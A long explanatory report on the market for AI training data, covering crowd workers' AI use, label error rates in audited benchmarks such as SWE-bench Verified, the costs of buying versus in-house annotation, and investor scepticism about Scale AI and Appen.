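Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often crowd workers used AI to do their tasks, about six months after ChatGPT came out. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts, and trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed. The program classified 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Records of what the workers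 typed and pasted supported the result. Because the sample was so small, the uncertainty range is 20% to 61%, and summarising is an unusually easy task to give to a chatbot.

By 2025, the share of workers who used AI to answer depended heavily on the site they were recruited from. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a site aimed at academic researchers, in July and August 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI, or whose copying and pasting suggested it. The rate was 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure may be somewhat too high, because careless workers may have ticked the box about AI at random. But some of the answers are hard to explain without AI use. When the survey asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people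 flagged in the main comparisons named a scientist, often Alan Turing, while only one of the others did.

Technical barriers worked poorly. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of people may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, where few people used AI to begin with, they detected no AI use after politely asking people not to use it. They also found that the flagged answers resembled each other more than the rest did, which makes voting unreliable.

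Researchers often notice AI-generated responses only from the style of the writing. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds reported seeing such responses, and most of the 44 cited an AI-like style as a sign. Judging by style would miss workers who use AI carefully and wrongly flag some honest ones. All three studies concern open crowds doing work for academics, so the rates among specialists at Surge or Mercor could be quite different.

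### Mistakes in finished data

Audits of published collections show roughly how many mistakes get through. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Software flagged labels that looked wrong given how a trained model classified similar examples. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it. On average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with rates from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches.

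Northcutt's team counted label errors in 2,916 of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers use for testing, a rate of 5.8%. ImageNet's creators had measured 99.7% accuracy, but on a different sample. The 2,916 include 597 photographs in which workers saw both the labelled object and another one, so those labels were incomplete rather than false. But the team may have missed some errors, because it never checked images that the software had not flagged. An error rate of about 5% seems a fair estimate.

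Newer audits rely more on AI. For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). They looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to give the official answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong. A panel of AI judges judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be wrongly labelled. According to one official answer, women in Japan are expected to lead business meetings. The study's rates for flagged and unflagged questions together imply that roughly 7% of all the questions had a wrong or debatable answer.

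Many of those errors came from older benchmarks that builders had copied from, or from mechanical rules they had used to label answers, rather than from careless annotators. Land and Bikel also point out that a debatable preference comparison may do little harm in training, where many examples average out, but makes a poor test question.

Preference comparisons are particularly hard to audit because people can reasonably prefer different answers. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public collection of such comparisons. One AI judge marked 191 labels as wrong. At least two of three judges agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on only 38. These counts vary too widely to give a firm error rate, but the audit does give the developer a short list of the worst labels.

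Error rates can be much higher in specialist data. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), AI auditors flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Doctors agreed with the auditors in all seven cases they reviewed, but that is a very small sample. AI had helped produce the original answers, so the annotators were not responsible for all the mistakes.

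*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered 2,500 very hard questions from specialists and put them through two stages of expert review. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, later judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading. Scale's own recheck put the rate at 18%. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

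The organisers accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and that models fail all 50 along with a fifth of the other 950. The filter keeps 50 bad questions and 190 good ones, so filtering alone raises the share of bad questions from 5% to 21%.

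### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. It gives the model a bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the fix the model writes. OpenAI suspected that some of the tasks were unfair, so it recruited 93 experienced programmers to check 1,699 of them, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each programmer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand.

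To create the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three programmers rate each candidate task for vague instructions and unfair tests. It dropped a task if any one of them saw a serious problem, rather than taking a majority vote. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became the benchmark. Most leading developers then used it to compare their models.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct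 fix did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that were not in the instructions. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a model that fixed the bug but gave its function another name would fail.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the 138 tasks were the hardest for a strong model, and unfair tasks are bound to be common among those. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the overall rate would be 16%. The true rate is probably a little higher, since a model can also pass a flawed task.

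Even 16% is a lot after such a strict review. If three programmers each independently missed 30% of the faults, together they would miss fewer than 3%, so the reviewers probably tended to miss the same ones. Someone who can see the original fix can easily take the names in it for granted. By 2026, stronger models had written many correct fixes that the tests rejected, which made these faults easier to see.

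OpenAI abandoned the benchmark partly because of the faulty tests and partly because the tasks and their solutions were public, and all the leading models it examined could recall parts of them from training. Instead, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark built by Scale AI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of that benchmark, in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken and a separate review with five engineers per task counted 249. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for testing models, because the tests in open-source projects were meant only to check one particular fix.

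## Why developers buy labelled data instead of making it

A developer unhappy with the data it buys could employ the annotators itself, which would save the supplier's margin and let its engineers explain a misunderstood rule in person. Some developers do this, but most of the leading ones still rely heavily on suppliers. In September 2026, outside agencies were managing more than 10,000 contractors for OpenAI, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

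Developers buy labelled data mainly because they need many people for short periods, and different people each time. A developer might find that its chatbot makes mistakes in tax returns and want several hundred accountants for a month, then want nurses. 硅星人Pro reports that Mercor and its competitors often get requests with very little warning. Orders can end just as suddenly. 凤凰网 reports that Katya, the writer on the Mercor project, had worked for two days when the project was paused, and that a manager cancelled it a few days later. She lost the income she was saving for a deposit on a flat. Mercor's next offer came with a training session 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. The client could stop and start the work without hiring or dismissing anyone.

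For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and suppliers of training environments. One founder said the big suppliers appeal to developers because "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

### A worked example: 1,000 specialists for six weeks

Suppose a developer needs 1,000 specialists for six weeks, each working 20 hours a week at $80 an hour. That is 120,000 hours of work and $9.6 million in pay. A supplier with a gross margin of one third, which 茄子 gives as Mercor's margin in the second quarter of 2026, would charge $14.4 million.

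To do the work itself, the developer would first have to find and vet the specialists. If this costs $2,000 for each one it takes on, it would spend $2 million. It would also need permanent staff to recruit, pay and manage annotators and to maintain the labelling software. Forty employees at $250,000 a year each would cost $10 million. The total would be $21.6 million, 50% more than the supplier's price.

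The permanent staff cost the same however many projects they run, so the comparison depends on how many projects there are. The table below assumes that every project needs a new set of specialists.

| Six-week projects a year | Cost of buying | Cost of doing the work in-house |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14.4 million | $21.6 million |
| 3 | $43.2 million | $44.8 million |
| 4 | $57.6 million | $56.4 million |
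| 8 | $115.2 million | $102.8 million |

In-house work becomes cheaper than buying at four projects a year. The cost of permanent staff is the least certain assumption. If it were $20 million, the developer would need eight projects a year for in-house work to be cheaper, which is almost enough to keep the staff busy all year.

Employing the specialists all year would cost the developer far more. At the same weekly hours, their pay would come to $83.2 million, and the developer would have to find useful work for them in the other 46 weeks. A supplier can send them to other customers. If it spends $2,000 vetting a doctor who then works on projects for four customers, vetting costs $500 per project. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so an order for 1,000 people would take up about 3% of them. The supplier has less of an advantage if the order is for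 1,000 radiologists, because it will also have to search for most of them.

The example leaves out secrecy, which Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as a reason for keeping work in-house. A supplier that receives an order for thousands of tax problems learns what the developer wants its next model to do, and it may also work for a rival. Developers also avoid suppliers' margins by doing the work themselves, and in some fields, such as AI research, their own staff are already experts. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" as developers built up their data teams.

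### Tesla's labelling team

Tesla used to pay an outside supplier to label footage for its driver-assistance software. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said at a company event in August 2021 that Tesla took over the work because the supplier was slow and its labels were poor (CleanTechnica, 2021). Towards AI reported that Tesla had more than 1,000 labellers of its own by then.

Tesla's labelling work suits a permanent team unusually well. Its cars send in footage constantly, and the same people can label most of it. Tesla requires no experience in AI or labelling for its labelling jobs in Draper, Utah, according to its recruiting page. The labellers use Tesla's own software, so the company gets more out of training them if they stay. Some of the footage is also sensitive. Reuters (2026) describes a team in Palo Alto that needed special permission to watch clips of cars narrowly missing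 pedestrians.

Tesla also automated part of the work. Its software once labelled 10,000 clips in a week, which would have taken people several months, according to CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021). But Tesla still needed extra people at times. Former employees told Reuters that the Utah staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Managers also started new projects after news reports or social media posts showed the driving software making mistakes, for example at railway crossings.

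Tesla could move its own labellers between projects without negotiating a new contract. Former labellers complained of constantly shifting priorities, and said monotonous work and low pay caused high turnover. Tesla therefore had to keep recruiting and training replacements, which a supplier would otherwise have done.

### xAI's tutors

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has hired annotators directly since its early days to train its chatbot, Grok. It calls them tutors. In September 2025 they made up its largest team, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. xAI tested their skills and then, on September 12, laid off at least 500 of about 1,500. It told them that it no longer needed most of its generalists, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports. The next day it announced that it would immediately expand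 its team of specialists tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

A developer that used suppliers could have made this change by placing different orders. xAI promised to pay the people it laid off until their contracts ended or until November 30. If all 500 worked full time at $40 an hour, paying them for eleven weeks without work would cost xAI $8.8 million.

xAI also had to find the specialists. In early 2026 it tried to recruit accountants, scientists and even comedians, but by June it had paused hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The recruiting department was overwhelmed, and insiders did not expect the pause to be permanent, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* explains. Suppliers specialise in finding and vetting large numbers of experts quickly, and xAI had trouble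 doing this alone.

The pause did not cover everyone. Within a week, Liang reported a new search for Chinese-language tutors in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (2026). An engineer from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took over a human data team that included "hundreds of experts", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). The team therefore seems smaller than the 1,500 of the year before, though probably better qualified.

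Musk has since looked for data that doesn't require tutors. In August 2026 he told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from their work (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*, 2026). A month later, Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026) reported that SpaceX had discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups.

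Both cases fit the cost argument. Tesla's steady stream of similar footage suits permanent staff better than xAI's changing list of subjects. But Musk runs both companies and tends to prefer in-house production, so the two cases are weak evidence of what other developers would choose.

### Splitting the work with a supplier

Many developers keep some of the work and buy the rest. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI is building an in-house human data team to reduce its reliance on suppliers. OpenAI also has its own software platform, Feather, on which outside contractors work. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, by seanzcai, describes some other buyers that provide a training environment and pay suppliers to fill it with tasks and grading rules.

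A developer can design the work itself and still leave the recruiting to suppliers. OpenAI probably did this in Project Mercury, in which it had more than 100 former investment bankers build financial models for about $150 an hour. Its spokesperson said that it worked with the experts through outside suppliers, according to Particle News. People outside a developer can easily mistake such an arrangement for the end of outsourcing. One executive told The Deep View, a newsletter, that the project signalled "a shift toward vertical integration in data annotation".

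Chinese developers also differ in how much data they buy. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more from outside in 2026, and DeepSeek has created a post for a data buyer, according to 硅星人Pro. One supplier said Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, rarely buys from outside, though Kourabi and Patel believe it is a customer of Surge. Some Chinese developers have their researchers label data while waiting for computing time. This costs little extra, but AI researchers can't do work that requires expertise in other fields, such as tax law.

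### Data can be reused, but mostly by its buyer

Most labelled data is made for one customer, even though a supplier could make a dataset once and sell it to every developer, as software companies do with their programs. A doctor who labels data can work for only one customer at a time, but anyone can copy the resulting file at almost no cost. Economists call a file like this non-rival, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

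One reason is that the value of a dataset depends on what the buyer already has. A set of 10,000 tax rubrics is worth a lot to a developer whose model is bad at tax, and little to one that already owns 50,000. A developer may also want data that its rivals lack.

The buyer gets most of the benefit when data is reused. OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites, on which models practise tasks such as ordering food, for about $20,000 each. Developers pay for each replica once and use it again for later models, according to Kourabi and Patel. 硅星人Pro reports that a developer can turn 100,000 purchased records into 300,000 by varying them. The supplier can hardly sell that customer the same material again, so it has to offer something different, such as material on another branch of law.

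Oderinwale and Kazlauskas distinguish four main ways of paying for training data. They also list free public collections, which limit what sellers can charge for similar material.

| Form of pricing | What the buyer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each item | $5,000 per HarperCollins book, or $1–4 per minute of video |
| Licence | Access to an existing collection, usually for a limited time | OpenAI's $16 million a year for the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith's archives |
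| Service | Work on data that already exists | Annotation by Scale AI |
| Commission | New data made to the buyer's specification | Experts' answers from Mercor |

Labelled data is mostly sold as a service or made to order. Even when a contract states a price per task, that price depends largely on the hours of work. The medical rubrics in the earlier example cost $1,200 each, within the range of $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for most training-environment tasks.

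### Paying for data before seeing it

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. Buyers don't know what it is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. If a supplier shows a developer 5,000 finished legal problems, the developer could keep a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that even a full inspection can't show whether the supplier had the legal right to sell the data.

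If buyers can't inspect the data, bad suppliers may drive out good ones. George Akerlof explained this in 1970 using the example of used cars, where sellers know which ones are "lemons" and buyers don't. Suppose half of all batches are good, cost $700,000 to make and are worth $1 million to a developer. The other half are bad, cost $150,000 to make and are worth $200,000. A developer that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $600,000. Suppliers of good batches would lose money at that price, so they would leave the market and only bad batches would remain.

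Commissioning data avoids Arrow's problem, that a buyer who inspects information before paying for it already has it, because the data doesn't exist yet when the developer and supplier agree on a price. But the developer still can't tell whether the supplier will do careful work, which is Akerlof's problem.

Huang and Pinson (2025), in *How to Purchase Labels?*, propose a way to choose labels without seeing them. The buyer has descriptions of houses, for example, but not the prices they sold for, which other people own. A program estimates how much each missing price would improve the buyer's model. If the buyer would pay φ for one unit of improvement and expects label *j* to bring an improvement of *l*ⱼ, that label is worth φ × *l*ⱼ. The seller has a minimum price, ηⱼ, so a sale makes sense when

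φ × *l*ⱼ ≥ ηⱼ

If a label is worth $200 to the buyer and the seller wants at least $80, it could sell for any price in between. In tests on house prices and energy use, the method achieved better results with fewer labels than conventional approaches. But it assumes that the labels are correct, which is reasonable for recorded house prices but less so for an annotator's opinion of a legal brief.

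### Pilots, rival suppliers and ablations

Developers deal with this uncertainty partly by using the pilot batch to judge the supplier as well as the guidelines. A pilot of 40 tasks at $1,200 each costs $48,000, and the developer can keep the tasks it has paid for. But a supplier hoping for a large order may put its best people on the pilot and weaker ones on the rest.

This is riskier for suppliers when a developer uses several at once, because the developer can compare their work and move its orders. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen companies that make training environments and is often a new company's first customer. They think Anthropic wants enough competition to push prices down. To manage so many suppliers, Anthropic has built a platform and requires most of them to use particular software frameworks. OpenAI spends more in total but uses fewer suppliers.

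The most direct test of a batch of data is an ablation. The developer trains two copies of a model identically, except that only one gets the batch, and then gives both the same test. If the copy with the batch scores 64% and the other scores 61%, the batch appears to have added three points. But on a test of 1,000 questions, two equally good models can easily score a point or two apart by chance. A pilot of 40 tasks would rarely make a measurable difference to a large model, so developers mostly have to judge pilots by reading the tasks.

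An ablation also measures how useful a batch is to one developer, not how good the data is. Accurate data may add nothing if the model has already learned the same things elsewhere. The developer has usually paid for the batch by the time it gets the result, so the result mainly affects the next order. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers now run ablations and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess.

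Developers have good reason to be picky about the quality of the tasks they buy. Mechanize, which sells training environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it uses in training. A faulty $200 task could therefore waste twelve times its price in computing. Mechanize benefits if customers believe this estimate, but even if the true figure were much lower, buying very cheap tasks might not save money.

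### The price of exclusivity

A supplier can spread the cost of experts' time, software and checking by selling the same dataset to several customers. A vice-president of Mercor told 硅星人Pro that the company does this with some datasets and designs others with one developer for that developer's sole use.

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If a supplier charges $400,000 for a non-exclusive copy, an exclusive sale at 4.5 times that price brings in $1.8 million. The supplier would need five non-exclusive customers to earn more, which is a lot when about five developers do most of the buying. Kourabi and Patel report that most companies that make environments have only one to three customers, and that most sell under exclusive contracts.

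The extra $1.4 million buys a developer only the assurance that its rivals won't get the same data. This may be worthwhile for a skill that would set its model apart. A developer trying to catch up has less reason to pay for exclusivity, since its rivals probably have similar data already.

### Whether labelled data is a commodity

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas recount that grain traders argued constantly about quality until official grades and futures contracts gave them common standards. The trade in labelled data has no such grades. Simple labels, such as boxes around cars, come closest to being a commodity, because a developer can specify the accuracy it wants and several suppliers can provide it. Anthropic's purchasing may eventually create common standards for some kinds of training environment.

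Suppliers of most expert data are in effect selling contract labour, because each new order takes as much work as the last. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it looks more like a staffing agency than a software company. Replica websites and ready-made datasets are more like software, because a second copy costs almost nothing to make. But a supplier that signs an exclusive contract can't sell that copy to another customer.

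## Why investors doubted labelling companies

Scale AI was growing quickly by 2020, but many investors still thought labelling was a poor business, for four main reasons. A labelling company has to pay for more of its annotators' time whenever it sells more labels. Competitors can undercut it. Better algorithms might make its work unnecessary. And because a few large customers usually provide most of its income, it can suddenly lose much of its revenue.

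The low status of the work probably made these objections more persuasive. Google researchers interviewed AI practitioners for a paper titled *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan et al., 2021). People who see labelling as a chore probably assume that anyone can do it, although ImageNet's creators had found it hard to do well. But Scale also benefited from this attitude. Not Boring's 2021 essay argues that Scale faced less competition from large technology companies because they considered their AI teams too valuable to spend time on annotation.

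### The investors who backed Scale anyway

Many investors had doubts, but Scale found backers throughout. Y Combinator paid $120,000 for 7% of the company in 2016, which implies a valuation of $1.7 million. Over the next eight years Scale raised about $1.6 billion more.

| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | What Scale said the round was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $4.5 million | Accel | Not published | More staff and more kinds of training data |
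| August 2018 | $18 million | Index Ventures | $90 million | Labelling for self-driving cars |
| August 2019 | $100 million | Founders Fund | Over $1 billion | A labelled-data platform for many industries |
| December 2020 | $155 million | Tiger Global | Over $3.5 billion | Software for managing data and AI development |
| April 2021 | $325 million | Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Tiger Global | $7.3 billion | Running the whole process of AI development for customers |
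| May 2024 | $1 billion | Accel | $13.8 billion | A "data foundry" for generative AI, and tests of models |

Scale's stated purpose changed considerably from one funding round to the next. *Announcing Our Series A With Accel* (Wang, 2017) described the company's original goal as the simplest API for training data. Index Ventures' 2018 announcement quoted a self-driving engineer who said that Scale let his team concentrate on technology rather than on organising labelling. PitchBook's figure of $90 million for that round comes from Bernard and Efrati, in *Supplier to Self-Driving Car Makers Nears Financing at $1 Billion Valuation*. A year later, Scale called labelled data the critical bottleneck for the whole field.

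From 2020 Scale talked more about software. It had just launched Nucleus, a program that helps customers find faults in their data, and in 2021 it offered to manage every stage of building a model. Investors who disliked labelling could therefore hope labelling would lead to a better business. By 2024 Scale had returned to data. The Stack reports that Wang wanted to use the new money to make data abundant, produce harder data for more capable models, and measure what those models could do.

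Some investors did not share these doubts. Accel's *Our Continued Investment in Scale* (2019) ranks Scale among the fastest-growing businesses the firm had seen. Accel had led Scale's first large round, and it also led the 2024 round.

### A service whose costs grow with its sales

Unlike a software company, a labelling company has to pay for new work with every order, which lowers its gross margin. In February 2020, Casado and Bornstein, two investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The New Business of AI (and How It’s Different From Traditional Software)*. It put typical gross margins at 60–80% for software companies, 50–60% for AI companies and 30–50% for service companies.

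The estimate of 50–60% margins was for AI companies in general, not labelling suppliers, and it is rough because it comes from interviews with several founders. Most of those AI companies sold products built on AI models, and labelling was one of the costs that reduced their margins. Many spent up to 10–15% of their revenue on collecting and labelling new data to keep their models accurate. A labelling supplier that sells people's time fits better in the margin range for services companies.

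Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025) gives a gross margin of about 39% for 2024, up three percentage points from the year before. That is well above the 24% in Asplund's report on Scale, but far below a typical software company's margin.

Appen (2026) reports a loss of $4.5 million on revenue of $119.9 million for the first half of 2026. Appen spent $75.9 million on crowd workers and project staff, which left $44.0 million. Most other operating costs, such as permanent staff and computing, came to $37.9 million. The remaining $6.1 million did not cover $8.1 million of depreciation and amortisation, mainly the cost of software that Appen had developed earlier. Currency losses and some smaller items made up the rest of the loss. With a software company's margin of 70%, Appen would have had $83.9 million left after paying crowd workers and project staff, instead of $44.0 million.

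Scale's supporters replied that its software would do more and more of the labelling. According to Not Boring, Scale had lowered its prices in the two years to 2021 and still raised its margins "dramatically", making it look more like a software business. The writer had invested in Scale and gave no figures. Sacra's *Scale AI valuation mismatch*, written after the Meta deal, puts the gross margin at only about 50% and describes the company as closer to a managed service.

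Investors nevertheless valued Scale like a software company. Sacra calculates that Scale's 2021 valuation was 9.7 times its expected revenue, compared with 1.7 times for Telus, the owner of Lionbridge's former data business. Scale's multiple was probably even higher, because 9.7 implies revenue of about $750 million, close to the run rate that Sacra estimates for 2023. Asplund puts 2022 revenue at about $290 million, which gives a multiple of 25.

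A company with a low gross margin can still make good profits. Appen's *2020 Annual Report* shows underlying earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of A$108.6 million, or 18% of its A$599.9 million revenue, while the company was paying a crowd of more than a million people. A low gross margin is therefore a weak reason to avoid a labelling company however low its price, though it is a good reason not to value one like a software company.

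### A commodity that rivals can undercut

If labels are a commodity, suppliers will have to keep cutting prices to win orders. Cai (2023), in *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers*, expected Scale to profit from the AI boom unless somebody else could do the job "better or cheaper". Casado and Bornstein had warned that an AI company's data often belongs to its customers or becomes a commodity over time. Even Not Boring admitted that customers could leave Scale's annotation service fairly easily.

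The venture capital firm Greenoaks turned down a chance to invest in Scale before it helped lead the company's 2021 round. Its founder, Neil Mehta, told Not Boring that he had thought of annotation as a commodity service. He later came to see it as "the source of truth", because nothing else in an AI system works if the labels are wrong. Changing his mind late was expensive, because Scale's valuation had risen about sevenfold since 2019.

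Mehta's argument shows that labels are important, but important products, such as wheat, can still be commodities. A better test of whether a product is a commodity, which Not Boring also uses, is whether a supplier can charge more than its competitors. Scale apparently could, because some customers would pay extra for contracts with stricter terms on quality and speed. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since it comes from conversations and interview transcripts, but Appen's experience supports it. Former employees told CNBC (2023) that customers left Appen for Scale and Labelbox because its data was not as clean as they expected. Those customers did not treat all labels as the same, but they also found it easy to leave, which should have worried Scale too.

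Scale tried to make it harder for customers to leave by selling finished models as well as labels. The financial company Brex wanted software that could read an invoice and pay it with one click. Brex's chief executive, Henrique Dubugras, told Not Boring that specialist products had been about 70% accurate, while Scale's combination of a model and human checkers came very close to 100%. He said Brex would have to start over if it left Scale.

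This was a sensible answer to the objection, but it did not become Scale's main business. Wang said that 90% of the business now came from spending on generative AI (Goldman, 2024, *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*), so invoice reading for companies like Brex was probably a small part of Scale's work.

Wang gave Goldman a different reply to the commodity objection, saying that further improvements in models would be hard and would need new kinds of data. A supplier that can find good poets or accountants has fewer competitors than one that finds people to spot hot dogs. But this advantage lasts only until competitors learn to recruit the same people, so a supplier has to keep finding harder work to sell.

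### Algorithms that need fewer labels

Investors worried about two kinds of automation. Software could take over the annotators' work, which Scale wanted anyway because it would lower costs. The more serious threat was that models would learn without labels, so customers would no longer need to buy them.

By 2021 researchers had made a lot of progress with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, as language models do in pre-training. That spring Facebook released DINO, a vision system that could pick out the objects in a picture without having trained on labelled pictures. Facebook published the code and the trained model, so Scale's customers could use both for free.

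Not Boring's writer thought this was the strongest argument against Scale and asked Wang about it. Wang replied that self-supervised learning would change where labels were needed rather than end the demand for them. He said a model trained this way has reasonable basic abilities but needs labelled data for fine-tuning, a further round of training that makes it useful for a particular purpose. He pointed to OpenAI, whose researchers were already studying how to use labelled data to improve such models.

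That prediction turned out to be right. Developers later paid annotators for help with post-training, including RLHF. Wang told Goldman that Scale's annual recurring revenue had tripled in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Scale had been working on language models since at least 2019, when it helped OpenAI train GPT-2.

Wang also argued that total demand for labels would rise if each model needed fewer of them. He compared labels to computer chips, whose sales grew as they became more efficient because people found new uses for them. But if a new method needs 50 labels per model where the old one needed 100, suppliers sell more labels only if developers train more than twice as many models.

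Wang was right that the market would grow, and Scale's revenue tripled between 2022 and 2024. But this doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth, and that part of his explanation is harder to test. Chatbots were a new product with many possible uses, and developers would have wanted data for them even if older kinds of training had not become cheaper.

The change also did little to help suppliers whose skills no longer matched the work. Kim Stagg, a vice-president at Appen, told CNBC that much of the company's earlier work had been simple judgements, such as whether a search result was good. Generative AI required talented writers and specialists in subjects such as medicine. Lisa Braden-Harder, who ran Appen until 2015, doubted that its labelling experience was still an advantage.

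### A few customers with most of the money

Peter Thiel, co-founder of Founders Fund, responded to the worry about customers when his firm led Scale's 2019 round. He said that AI companies would come and go, but Scale would last because it supplied the most important ones. A supplier to every self-driving company does not need to guess which of them will succeed. Scale also signed up customers in other fields, including the US Defense Department and PayPal.

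Having multiple customers protects a supplier if one fails, but it helps less if several cut their spending at the same time or if most of the money comes from one group of them. By 2024, generative AI provided 90% of Scale's business, so Scale had largely replaced its dependence on self-driving companies with dependence on AI developers.

In early 2024, Scale told prospective investors to expect more than $1 billion in revenue for the year, but it took in about $870 million and also missed its profit target, according to The Information. Another article in The Information says that customers of Scale and its competitors had at times cut their spending, and concludes that these suppliers are not absolutely crucial.

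Wang had also predicted that annual recurring revenue would reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024. Sacra estimates that it reached $1.5 billion, up from $760 million in 2023. Steady growth between those two figures would have produced about $1.1 billion of revenue during 2024, far more than Scale's actual revenue. Either most of the growth came very late in the year or the estimates are too high. Customers can also stop their orders, so the term "recurring" overstates how dependable this revenue is.

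Weinberg, in *The Fuzzy Math Behind Scale AI's Valuation*, had already judged the $13.8 billion valuation of May 2024 almost certainly too high, whichever formula one used. But even after the missed targets, investors were close to buying about $150 million of shares from early employees at a valuation of around $25 billion, or 29 times 2024 revenue. Most of the buyers already owned shares in Scale. Meta's purchase later in 2025 set an even higher price, which was good for the sellers but doesn't show that Weinberg was wrong about the business.

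### Appen's rise and fall

Appen gave the doubters their best evidence. In *What ‘Appens’ next?*, the Australian fund manager Roger Montgomery recalls warnings he first published in 2019. He saw Appen as a labour-hire business whose rich customers would eventually automate its work, and he thought its shares were too expensive. Between August 2018 and February 2019, Appen had raised its earnings by $13 million to $20 million, and its market value had risen by A$1.8 billion.

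For more than a year he seemed to be wrong. Appen's shares rose from about A$25 in May 2019 to a peak of A$42.44 in August 2020, when the company was worth $4.3 billion. Capital Brief's *Appen is selling AI as its turnaround story* recounts that Australian investors grouped Appen with Afterpay and other popular technology stocks.

Appen's share price began to fall more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The day after the peak, the company published half-year results that disappointed investors, and in December 2020 it lowered its forecast, according to The Motley Fool's *Down 65% this year, where to next for the Appen share price?* (2022). In Morningstar's *Competition and covid weigh on Appen*, a fund manager who sold his shares that August says small customers had started to spend less and larger ones followed. Revenue for the second half of 2020 was 18% below the middle of analysts'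 estimates.

Appen's shares fell 21% in one day in May 2021, closing at A$11.63. The Motley Fool's *Appen (ASX:APX) share price* (2021) mentions a long-standing fear that smarter software would disrupt a company relying on a crowd of a million people. Yet Slator's *Appen Decline* reports that Appen's 2021 revenue was a record $447 million. Shareholders had lost most of their money before annual sales fell. A bidder offered A$9.50 a share in May 2022 but soon withdrew the offer.

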